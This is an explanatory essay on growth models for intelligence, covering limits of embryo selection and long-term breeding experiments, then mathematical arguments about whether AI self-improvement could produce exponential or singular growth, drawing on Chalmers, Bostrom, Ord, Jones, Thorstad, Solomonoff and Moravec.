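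The equation has no term for the level already reached, so growth is linear as long as breeders select equally hard and heritability and the spread of the trait stay the same. Shulman and Bostrom's limits of 65 points for five generations and 130 for ten are also linear, at 13 points a generation, but they expected diminishing returns to keep the real gains lower. They concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects in the next 50 years, but that large effects could accumulate over several generations.

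### Maize and racehorses

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. He and his successors analysed the ears in each generation and planted seed from roughly the best fifth. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that they had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil by 2005. Oil content rose from about 47 grams per kilogram to 224 by generation 100. By generation 61, the high-oil and low-oil strains already differed by 34 times the original population's standard deviation.

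The high-oil strain gained 2.2 (±0.7) grams of oil per kilogram in each of the first nine generations, and 1.6 grams per generation between generations 59 and 100. Growth was close to linear in grams, but as a percentage of the oil already present, each gain fell from nearly 5% to less than 1%.

Dudley puts realised heritability, which breeders calculate from the response they get, at 0.50 in the first nine generations and only 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. By the breeder's equation, the selection differential must have risen from about 4 grams to about 20 for the gains to stay near 2 grams. It rose because the ears had become more varied, so the best fifth stood further above the rest. The gains stayed steady because the fall in heritability and the rise in the selection differential nearly cancelled out, which nobody could have counted on in advance.

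*Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize* compared 61 generations of results with earlier short-term predictions. Extending the trend line gave seriously inaccurate predictions in at least 9 of 12 cases, and a formula for the response to selection did little better. Selection for low oil stopped working when the kernels had almost no oil left.

Other species mostly show the same steady progress. *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* (Hill, 2008) describes quail whose weight increased almost linearly for nearly 80 generations after the first 20, and mice that were still getting heavier after 100, though the gains showed signs of levelling off. Modern broiler chickens weigh about four and a half times as much at six weeks as a 1957 strain raised on the same feed.

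Racehorses are the exception. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly changed since about 1950, and greyhounds have also stopped getting faster. The breeder's equation predicts steady improvement in racehorses, because breeders favor the fastest stallions and studies put the heritability of racing performance near 50%. Hill considers several explanations, including a physical limit on speed and a lack of mutations that would make horses faster, and says he does not know which is right.

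Intelligence may respond to selection more like running speed in horses than oil content in maize kernels. A maize plant can make more oil by storing less starch, but a fast horse needs its heart, lungs, muscles and bones to work together, and a brain also depends on many parts working together. Breeders selected horses for speed for two centuries, but nobody has run a comparable programme for human intelligence, so more of the easy improvements may remain.

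### Hsu's argument for very large gains

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, Hsu (2014) argued that existing variants are enough for selection to raise intelligence far beyond that of any person who has ever lived. Hsu, a physicist, estimated that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that their effects mostly add up.

If a person's genome were 10,000 fair coin tosses, with heads for each favourable variant, the average person would have 5,000 heads and the standard deviation would be 50. Someone with all 10,000 heads would be 5,000 heads, or 100 standard deviations, above average. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu converted this to "IQs of order 1,000", while granting that IQ might not mean anything at that level.

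Hsu thinks most of the harmful variants are likely to be rare, which this version leaves out. In another of his examples, the unfavourable version of each variant has a frequency of 10%. The average person then carries 1,000 unfavourable variants, with a standard deviation of 30, so removing them all adds 33 standard deviations instead of 100. These standard deviations cover only the genetic part of intelligence, so if genes explain half the variance in IQ, each is worth 10.6 points and the total is about 350 points above average. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit between 100 and 300 points.

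Even the lower figures far exceed the six standard deviations that Hsu suggests for the mathematician John von Neumann, but they depend heavily on the number of variants. With 1,000 variants instead of 10,000, the room for improvement falls from 33 standard deviations to about 10. Hsu estimated the number of variants from genetic differences among several thousand people, and he reported that the noise in his data was somewhat larger than the signal. He also said in 2014 that geneticists would be able to predict cognitive ability from DNA within ten years. The 2022 scores explained 4.9% within families, which is still far from that.

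### Why the total might be much smaller

No one has come close to Hsu's best possible genome. If each of 10,000 unfavourable variants has a frequency of 10%, the chance of inheriting none of them is about 1 in 10^457. In Hsu's example, people three standard deviations below and above average carry about 1,100 and 900 unfavourable variants. The forecast for someone with none therefore relies on evidence that effects add up in people who carry about 1,000.

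Hsu gives good reasons to expect genetic effects to look additive within the ordinary range. If two interacting variants are each rare, few people carry both, so their interaction contributes little to the differences among people. This explains why simple additive models work well in dairy cattle and maize. But it also means researchers would learn little from population data about interactions that matter a great deal in an engineered genome. Dudley cites a study of broiler chickens in which the same stretch of DNA had a major effect in one genetic background and none in another.

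Additive effects could be misleading. Suppose hundreds of variants each make connections in some part of the brain slightly denser, and intelligence is highest at a density somewhat above average. Nearly everyone is below that density, so each variant appears to raise intelligence. Someone who received all of them would far overshoot the best density and might do worse than average. Researchers could notice this and stop if they tested each generation, but not if they built the final genome in one step.

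Selection can also damage other traits. In dairy cattle, breeding for milk has reduced fertility by about 1% a year. In the high-oil maize, starch fell from 435 to 336 grams per kilogram between generations 65 and 100. A researcher bred fruit flies for more bristles over 80 generations. When the selection stopped, much of the gain disappeared because some of the variants responsible were harmful.

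Breeders can often reduce such harms by selecting for health at the same time. For instance, commercial chickens developed worse legs as they became heavier over generations, until breeders began selecting for leg strength too. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, genetic variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with less disease, so the first gains in people might also improve health. But this correlation comes from people within the ordinary range of intelligence and could reverse beyond that range.

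Physiology may set another limit. The post *The biological intelligence explosion* suggests that a person could easily eat enough to supply a brain using ten times as much energy. A reader replied that ten times the blood flow to the brain would be about twice the whole body's normal flow. The author agreed that blood supply and heat could be a problem.

### Editing and selection in cell culture

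Gene editing could change variants directly, without the need for a favourable combination to arise. *Embryo editing* used a 2015 study to estimate that 15 edits could add about 6 IQ points and 30 edits about 14. These figures are probably too high. The study's top variants ranked highly partly because chance errors made some look stronger than they are, and an edit adds nothing if the embryo already carries the better version.

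Editors also need to know which variant causes a difference. A polygenic score can use a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with one that does, but editing that variant would achieve nothing. Each edit can also damage DNA elsewhere. If editors start with the variants that have the largest effects, later edits will add less, so the gains will shrink unless editors learn to make more edits at once.

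Iterated embryo selection would run several rounds of selection in the laboratory. Researchers would choose the best of a set of embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and cross these to make the next set. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes a description by Shulman and Bostrom that allows six months or less for the cells to mature. If a full round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, compared with 250 years for ten human generations. Iterated selection wouldn't increase the gain per round, and it would need many donors at the start to avoid inbreeding.

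Neither large-scale embryo editing nor iterated embryo selection is ready. *How to Make Superbabies* presents the editing as a plan that still faces technical barriers. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies the difficulty of making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells as the main obstacle to selection. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs instead, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

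### Can later steps be larger?

The gains from selection can grow for a while if favourable variants start out rare. A variant contributes most to the differences among people when half of all copies in the population are the favourable version, so selection that makes rare favourable variants more common also increases the variation available to the next round. Raising their frequency from 20% to 50% increases the genetic standard deviation by a quarter. Dudley estimates that favourable oil variants had a frequency of about 20% in the original maize, which may help explain why the high-oil ears became more varied.

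Hsu's account of intelligence implies the reverse. If unfavourable variants are already rare, making them rarer reduces the variation and shrinks the gains. Suppose breeders in his 10,000-variant example had a perfect genetic score and chose parents one genetic standard deviation above average in every generation. The first ten generations would gain 9.3 of the original standard deviations, the next ten 7.9 and the ten after that 6.4. This slowdown is gradual enough that the curve would look straight at first.

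Variation can also come from new sources. Hill argues that much of the later progress in long experiments must have come from new mutations, which add roughly 0.1% to heritability in each generation. Others think that selection reveals variation by changing the genetic background, so that variants with no previous effect begin to affect the trait. In the simulations Dudley cites, such interactions prolonged the linear response to selection but did not speed it up. Both mechanisms can delay the slowdown, but neither makes the gains grow exponentially.

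When breeding programmes sped up, the cause was usually outside the genes. After the Illinois breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the protein gain in the high-protein maize rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per kilogram per generation, presumably because the plants could now make use of variants for higher protein. Genetic gains in American dairy cattle accelerated until the 1990s as breeders adopted better records and statistical methods. Human enhancement could differ because enhanced people might become better geneticists and speed up the research that produces their successors.

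Such research could increase the gains from embryo selection only up to a limit. Replacing a score that explains 4.9% of the variance with a perfect one that explains 50% would make each step 3.2 times as large. Increasing the number of embryos from ten to 1,000 would roughly double the step again. Larger or faster gains would have to come from editing or from shorter generations. Iterated selection offers shorter generations, but the embryos chosen along the way never grow up, so all ten rounds would rely on what the people who started them knew or learned in the meantime.

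## When does each generation improve the next by more than the last?

Enhanced people might become better geneticists, and better AI models might become better AI researchers. In both cases, the size of each gain depends on how good the previous generation was at producing successors. For the gains to keep growing, a more capable generation also has to be better at this, by enough to outweigh any increase in the difficulty of the remaining improvements.

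### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into steps and identified the one it depends on most, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that whenever minds gain intelligence, their skill at designing other minds rises proportionately.

In his formal version, G measures some ability, and G′ is the highest G that a mind could give to a mind it designs. The thesis requires that if one mind's G is 10% higher than another's, its G′ is at least 10% higher too. Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a machine with a G of 110. The machine's G is 10% higher than theirs, so it can build one with a G of at least 121, which can build one with a G of at least 133. G grows at least exponentially from one generation to the next, and 49 generations multiply it by more than 100.

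G could be an ability other than intelligence, like programming skill. But then people would care about the explosion only if other abilities, such as doing science or making peace, rose along with G.

The thesis is weaker if "proportionate" refers to differences instead of percentages. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers restated it as the claim that an increase of δ in a mind's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If δ is 10 points, the sequence runs 100, 110, 120, 130, which is linear growth. Both versions eventually take machines far beyond human level, which was all Chalmers wanted to show, but a forecaster who needs exponential growth has to defend the percentage version. Chalmers also conceded that his argument would probably fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he limited it to measures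 that fit our intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions come from comparing people and animals, so they help little in judging how far apart two superhuman minds are.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step has to be at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but they don't show whether steps of that size will always be available.

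Chalmers defends this claim only briefly. He argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet that difference was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it doesn't show that returns stay high. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and the machines he designed could not design anything themselves.

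A teacher pointed out to Chalmers that the same reasoning seems to apply to teaching. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do. Training teachers is one of those things, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted this would happen, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and pupils' brains have limited capacity. He thought designing AI might differ from teaching in these respects. Whether it does is an empirical question, so we can't answer it with Good's argument.

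### Neutrons and minds

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the problem as one of returns on investment. A mind can invest its thinking in getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which give it more thinking to invest. He called the gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and introduced it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

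In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

Fermi had time to react because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear with a delay. Without them, k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. At that k, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations however long each one lasts, so the reaction would have been 1,200 times faster only because its generations were shorter.

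Yudkowsky meant the reactor as an illustration and not as evidence about AI. He used k as a metaphor to compare three positions:

- If k is well below 1, the explosion fizzles. Suppose the return on an amount of work w is only log(w). An AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 6.91. If it reinvests those as well, it gets 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested their discoveries, and no single AI would contribute more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double every month to a year.
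- If k is well above 1, AI improves explosively. Human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to brains did not become drastically harder to find. People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, but an AI could.

Yudkowsky called his own summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is relevant to how hard it was to improve brains up to the human level, but it provides little information about minds far above that level.

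Physicists can count neutrons, so k has a definite value for them, but nobody can count units of intelligence, so a k for minds depends on the scale used. Even a large k gives only exponential growth if it stays constant. In a nuclear explosion k may be about 2.3, which means each generation has about 2.3 times as many neutrons as the last. For each generation's percentage gain to exceed the previous one, k has to rise.

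### Bostrom's ratio

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, lists his three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow transition takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. According to Thorstad, Bostrom considered a fast or moderate transition highly likely.

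Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time.

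In his main example, Bostrom supposes that a constant amount of human effort has been doubling a system's capability every 18 months. Each month's progress is then proportional to the capability already reached. Since the effort hasn't changed, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capability. Once the system contributes effort of its own, which also grows with its capability, growth becomes faster than exponential.

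Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. We can reproduce these dates by assuming that the system and its human developers contribute equally at the start, and that only the system's contribution grows. After t months, intelligence is then

I = 1 / (2^(1 − t/18) − 1)

which is 1 at the start and about 2 after 7.5 months. The last 500 of the thousandfold increase takes less than a day.

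This example assumes that constant effort has produced exponential progress. Thorstad disputes this, partly because chipmakers had to keep increasing their research effort. He finds most of Bostrom's other reasons for low recalcitrance plausible but too weak. Developers could probably quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, train AI on much more text, or run it on more hardware. But each of these could produce a burst of progress without starting a long explosion.

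Whether recalcitrance falls also depends on the scale. Suppose the system does all the work, so the effort equals I, and I rises at a rate of I². Each unit of I then takes 1/I units of effort, so recalcitrance falls as I grows. If B is the logarithm of I, it rises at a rate of I, so each unit of B always takes the same effort and recalcitrance is constant on that scale. I and B still reach infinity on the same date.

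### Equations for continuous growth

Toby Ord of Oxford University worked out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* which assumptions lead to which curves. He began with the equation

dA/dt = f(A)

where A is the level of capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and f is a rule that gives the speed at each level. The table shows some of the rules in Ord's appendix. Here t* is the date when A would reach infinity, and the logarithms are natural ones.

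| Speed of growth, f(A) | Level at time t, roughly | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−A) | log t | Logarithmic |
| Constant | t | Linear |
| √A | t² | Between linear and exponential |
| A | e^t | Exponential |
| A · log A | e^(e^t) | Doubly exponential |
| A · (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Singular |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Singular |

In the first row, each unit gained divides the speed by e (about 2.72), so the next unit takes about 2.72 times as long. In the exponential row, doubling the level doubles the speed. Growth is faster than exponential if doubling the level eventually more than doubles the speed, by an ever larger margin.

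The doubly exponential case takes four steps to solve:

1. Let B = log A. A small change in A changes B by that amount divided by A, so dB/dt = (1/A) · dA/dt.
2. Replacing dA/dt with A · log A gives dB/dt = log A, which is B.
3. A quantity that rises at a rate equal to its own level grows exponentially, so B = B₀ · e^t, where B₀ is its starting value.
4. Since A = e^B, it follows that A = e^(B₀ · e^t), or A₀^(e^t).

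The exponent e^t doubles every 0.69 units of time, and each doubling squares A. If A starts at 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Every squaring takes the same time, so A never reaches infinity.

With f(A) = A², A reaches infinity in finite time. Starting from 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. A also reaches infinity in finite time whenever f(A) = A^r and r is above 1. In general, growth is singular if the times for all the steps from the starting level to infinity add up to a finite total.

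Economists usually consider only powers of A, none of which gives growth between exponential and singular. Ord suggests one way A · log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others make more discoveries, in proportion to log A, their total output is A · log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for the same reason, and because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. But the range of rules between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and Ord notes that a slight increase in the difficulty of research could push growth out of it.

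### Equations for separate generations

These equations treat improvement as continuous, with every gain immediately speeding up the next. In reality, developers have to finish a model before it can help them build its successor. Ord therefore repeats the analysis with separate generations. Under the rule

next A = A + A²

a starting level of 1 leads to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, so growth is doubly exponential. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², also starts at 1 but reaches infinity after one unit of time, when the version with generations has only reached 2.

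No rule of this kind can produce singular growth if the generation time is fixed, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With generations of fixed length, any rule in which the speed grows more than proportionally to A produces growth that is faster than exponential but never singular, whereas in continuous time such growth required a very particular rule.

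AI generations can overlap, since developers can use a new tool in the middle of a training run. Ord also considers an equation without separate steps, in which the current speed of growth depends on the level a fixed time earlier. Growth can again be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

For generations of varying length, he proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

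- The generation times add up to a finite total, however many generations there are.
- The level rises without limit as generations continue.

The level A can reach infinity in a finite time even if each generation raises it only slightly. Suppose first that the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. These times add up to infinity, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time, even if each generation multiplies it by 2^A. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A. The times now add up to about 101 years, while the gains still add up to infinity, so A reaches infinity within those 101 years.

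Singular growth can therefore be slow for a long time. In the second example, the level rises by 1 in the first year and by only about 69 in the first 50 years. But by year 50 each generation would last about 4 × 10^−23 seconds, less time than light takes to cross an atom, so something would have stopped the process long before then.

Chalmers gave an example in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last and twice as fast. By Ord's theorem, this growth is singular because each generation takes half as long as the last. It would be singular even if each machine gained only one point of intelligence.

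### Human families and AI laboratories

Human generations last about 25 years. Reproductive technology might shorten them, but children have to grow up before they can do research, so infinitely many generations can't fit into a finite time. Human enhancement therefore can't produce singular growth, even if every generation improves the next by far more than the last.

If each generation gained 20%, enhanced people would take 95 years to double their intelligence, on whatever scale makes the percentage meaningful. Chalmers's 49 generations of 10% gains would take 1,225 years. Under the rule A + A², intelligence would reach 1,806 times its starting value in a century.

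An AI laboratory that needed three months to produce each model could complete the same four generations in a year. AI could therefore follow the same rule as human enhancement, but 100 times faster.

Different ways of improving AI also have different generation times. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, note that improvements to software have the shortest delays, since developers only have to train new models. Improvements to chip production have the longest, since companies have to build new factories.

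The economic modellers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI that speeds up the training of its successors. If every model took less time to train than the one before, the generation times might add up to a finite total. Ord instead expects the time per generation to reach a minimum. Some methods, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, already have very short cycles, but he thinks they would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

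With a minimum generation time, the level no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, but growth can still be fast. Suppose the first generation takes a year, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and each raises the level by 20%. Without a minimum, the level would reach infinity after ten years. With a minimum of one week, it rises about a thousandfold in the first 9.8 years, then grows exponentially by a factor of about 13,000 every year. Ord considers a similar sequence plausible, with exponential growth at the speed of human research, then faster-than-exponential growth while generations get shorter, then exponential growth at machine speed until progress approaches some limit.

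His results also show that a falling doubling time is a poor warning sign of singular growth. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, its doubling time would fall towards zero, but its level after t months would be about e^(0.05t²) times its starting value, which is finite on every date. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

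### Which results survive a logarithm

Under the rule A + A², each generation's gain is larger than the last. The table shows the same five generations with the base-2 logarithm applied once and then twice.

| Generation | A | log A | log(log A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 42 | 5.39 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 10.82 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 21.64 | 4.44 |

Growth is doubly exponential in the first column of levels, roughly exponential in the next and nearly linear in the last, where the gains shrink from 1.37 to 1.00. So whether each generation improves the next by more than the last depends on the scale chosen, as does whether growth is faster than exponential.

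The choice of intelligence scale doesn't affect whether growth is singular, unless the scale has a ceiling. Even then, the condition on generation times stays the same. That condition concerns years, which everyone measures the same way, so a forecaster can rule out singular growth in human families without deciding how to measure intelligence.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists often avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by letting A stand for something with clearer units. Their models mostly build on work by the economist Charles Jones, who proposed in 1995 that

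dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β is above 0, which means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in technology is slower than exponential. Jones argued that past growth was exponential because the number of researchers also grew exponentially.

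AI changes the model because software can supply the researchers. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) imagined AI that can do research as well as people, and used A for its computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. With computing power C, the amount of research labour is

L = C · A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1 − β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

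If C is constant, this has the form dA/dt = k · A^r, with

r = 1 + λ − β

Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies progress by 2^λ, but it also makes each further percentage gain 2^β times as hard to find. Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1.

Enhanced people benefit less from this feedback. Software that runs twice as efficiently immediately provides twice as many AI researchers, but better genes don't immediately add researchers. Enhanced people would have to speed up research by each doing better work.

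Small differences in r have large effects. In the table, A starts at 1, and k is 0.5 per year for every value of r.

| Years | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 269 | 1,808 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | Infinite |

After a year, the three levels differ by about 2%, probably too little to detect in practice. After 15 years, the highest is almost 4,000 times the lowest.

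Jones's equation offers a way to estimate from past data whether r is above 1. If technology has grown at a steady rate g while research effort grew at a rate n, the extra effort must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, so λ · n = β · g. β is therefore smaller than λ if technology grew faster than research effort. For example, if the efficiency of AI software doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, β would be half of λ, and r would be above 1.

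The answer depends on what counts as effort, because AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If past progress relied on rapidly growing computing power for experiments, an estimate that counts only the growth in researchers understates n and overstates the strength of the feedback. More AI researchers might then achieve little without more computing power, because they would be waiting for the same experiments to finish.

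The value of r also depends partly on the scale used for A. If we replace A with its square, an r of 1.5 becomes 1.25, and if we use its square root instead, it becomes 2. But no change of this kind moves r across 1, so whether an estimate is above or below 1 means more than its exact size.

Ord cautions that an r above 1 over some range of A is only limited evidence for continued acceleration, since the rule may change at higher levels. He also notes that the model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of AI labour, rather than of intelligence. The same AI would need less computing power to run, so more copies could work at once. He regards this as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also do research on becoming more intelligent. But a meaningful r for intelligence would require a scale of intelligence, and using efficiency was supposed to avoid that problem.

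### How strong is the case for explosive growth?

Thorstad argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is coherent and that AI might approach the human level, but he disputes the further claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad points out that even exponential growth might not be fast enough for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. An explosion therefore requires very rapid growth that continues through many doublings. Thorstad considers the claim that this will happen extraordinary, and thinks its supporters must provide correspondingly strong evidence.

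How extraordinary accelerating growth in intelligence sounds depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Some of the predicted consequences, such as machines becoming powerful enough to control humanity's future, don't depend on the scale, so Thorstad's demand for evidence has more force when applied to them.

Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas usually become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining fish are hard for anyone to catch, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't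 solve the problem.

But in Ord's version of Jones's equation, growth can be singular even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.8. After ten doublings of efficiency, each further percentage gain is 32 times as hard to find. But there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers, and their effective research effort is 256 times as large after allowing for duplicated work. The growth rate is therefore eight times what it was at the start. In Thorstad's pond analogy, the fish get harder to catch, but each catch adds more people to fish. New drugs and better crops don't do research, so drug companies and farmers had no such feedback.

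Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, so the disagreement is over how large β is compared with λ, and whether the two stay constant. He is right that a burst of easy progress shows little about either. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find at the same rate forever, which can slow growth but never stop it. Ord describes this as a by-product of the equation's simple form. If β rises as the best ideas run out, r can fall below 1 after years above it.

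Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work and the rest takes as long as before, the whole can't become more than ten times faster. Even a thousandfold speedup of the nine-tenths makes the whole only 9.9 times faster. This could prevent singular growth, but Ord points out that a tenfold speedup would still compress a decade of progress into each year, without changing the basic shape of the curve.

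Human population grew faster than exponentially for a long time, then stopped doing so. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the pattern of dA/dt = A². In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended such a curve and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. It did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but Thorstad cites United Nations projections from 2019 that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. In 1960, the length of a human generation was enough to rule out an infinite population in 2026, but not to predict when growth would slow or at what level.

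## What does the history of computer chips imply about growth in intelligence?

Computer chips have improved exponentially for half a century, and people who forecast machine intelligence often assume it will follow a similar curve. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noted that engineers could fit twice as many transistors (tiny switches) on a chip every two years. People now call this pattern Moore's law. Thorstad reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is a 33-millionfold increase, or 25 doublings in 50 years.

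Some forecasters assume that intelligence will follow the same growth curve as computer chips. Others argue that the curve will steepen once computers do the research that improves them.

### Two years, one year, six months

Suppose human researchers double chip speed every two years. Then AI researchers take over, running on these chips and at first thinking as fast as people. Their first doubling takes two years, after which they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth three. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which chip speed would be infinite.

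Most of the growth comes at the very end. After three years, chips would be only four times as fast as at the start. One day before the end, they would be about 1,460 times as fast, and the next doubling would take 12 hours.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces this argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, and Yudkowsky gave a version of it in a 1996 essay. The original was slower and more detailed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that society buys artificial scientists gradually:

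dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys capacity equal to that of the whole human community. A is set at 0.173 so that a community of constant size halves the cost of computing power every four years.

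The community's size becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. When R is 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double, and it reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before it becomes infinite. Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high" but that a hundredfold increase was very likely. He set the starting point 40 years ahead, in 2025, when he expected 10,000 machines with the capacity of a human brain to cost $100 million.

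He also identified the most important assumption, that costs would keep falling exponentially. Costs had fallen that way only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He wrote that there was only faith, based on past performance, that technologies nobody had yet discovered would continue the trend.

In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called the four-year series an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. He saw no justification for extending the doublings forever or for assuming that AIs would have the same abilities as human researchers. The series also left out any increase in intelligence, as opposed to speed.

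### How slowly can speed rise?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much he could weaken the argument and still get infinite computer speed. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite on a finite date. If people and computers both contribute, speed follows the same curve as in Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion.

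Moravec considered the starting assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He therefore let speed rise more slowly with knowledge, and was surprised by how little this changed. Speed still became infinite if it rose as the square of knowledge, as it would, for example, if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to what people and machines knew. If speed was only proportional to knowledge, it grew exponentially.

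In a follow-up paper, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any exponent above 1 leads to an infinity in a finite time. An exponent of 2 gets there after one unit of time and an exponent of 1.01 after 100 units, so a weaker feedback only postpones the date.

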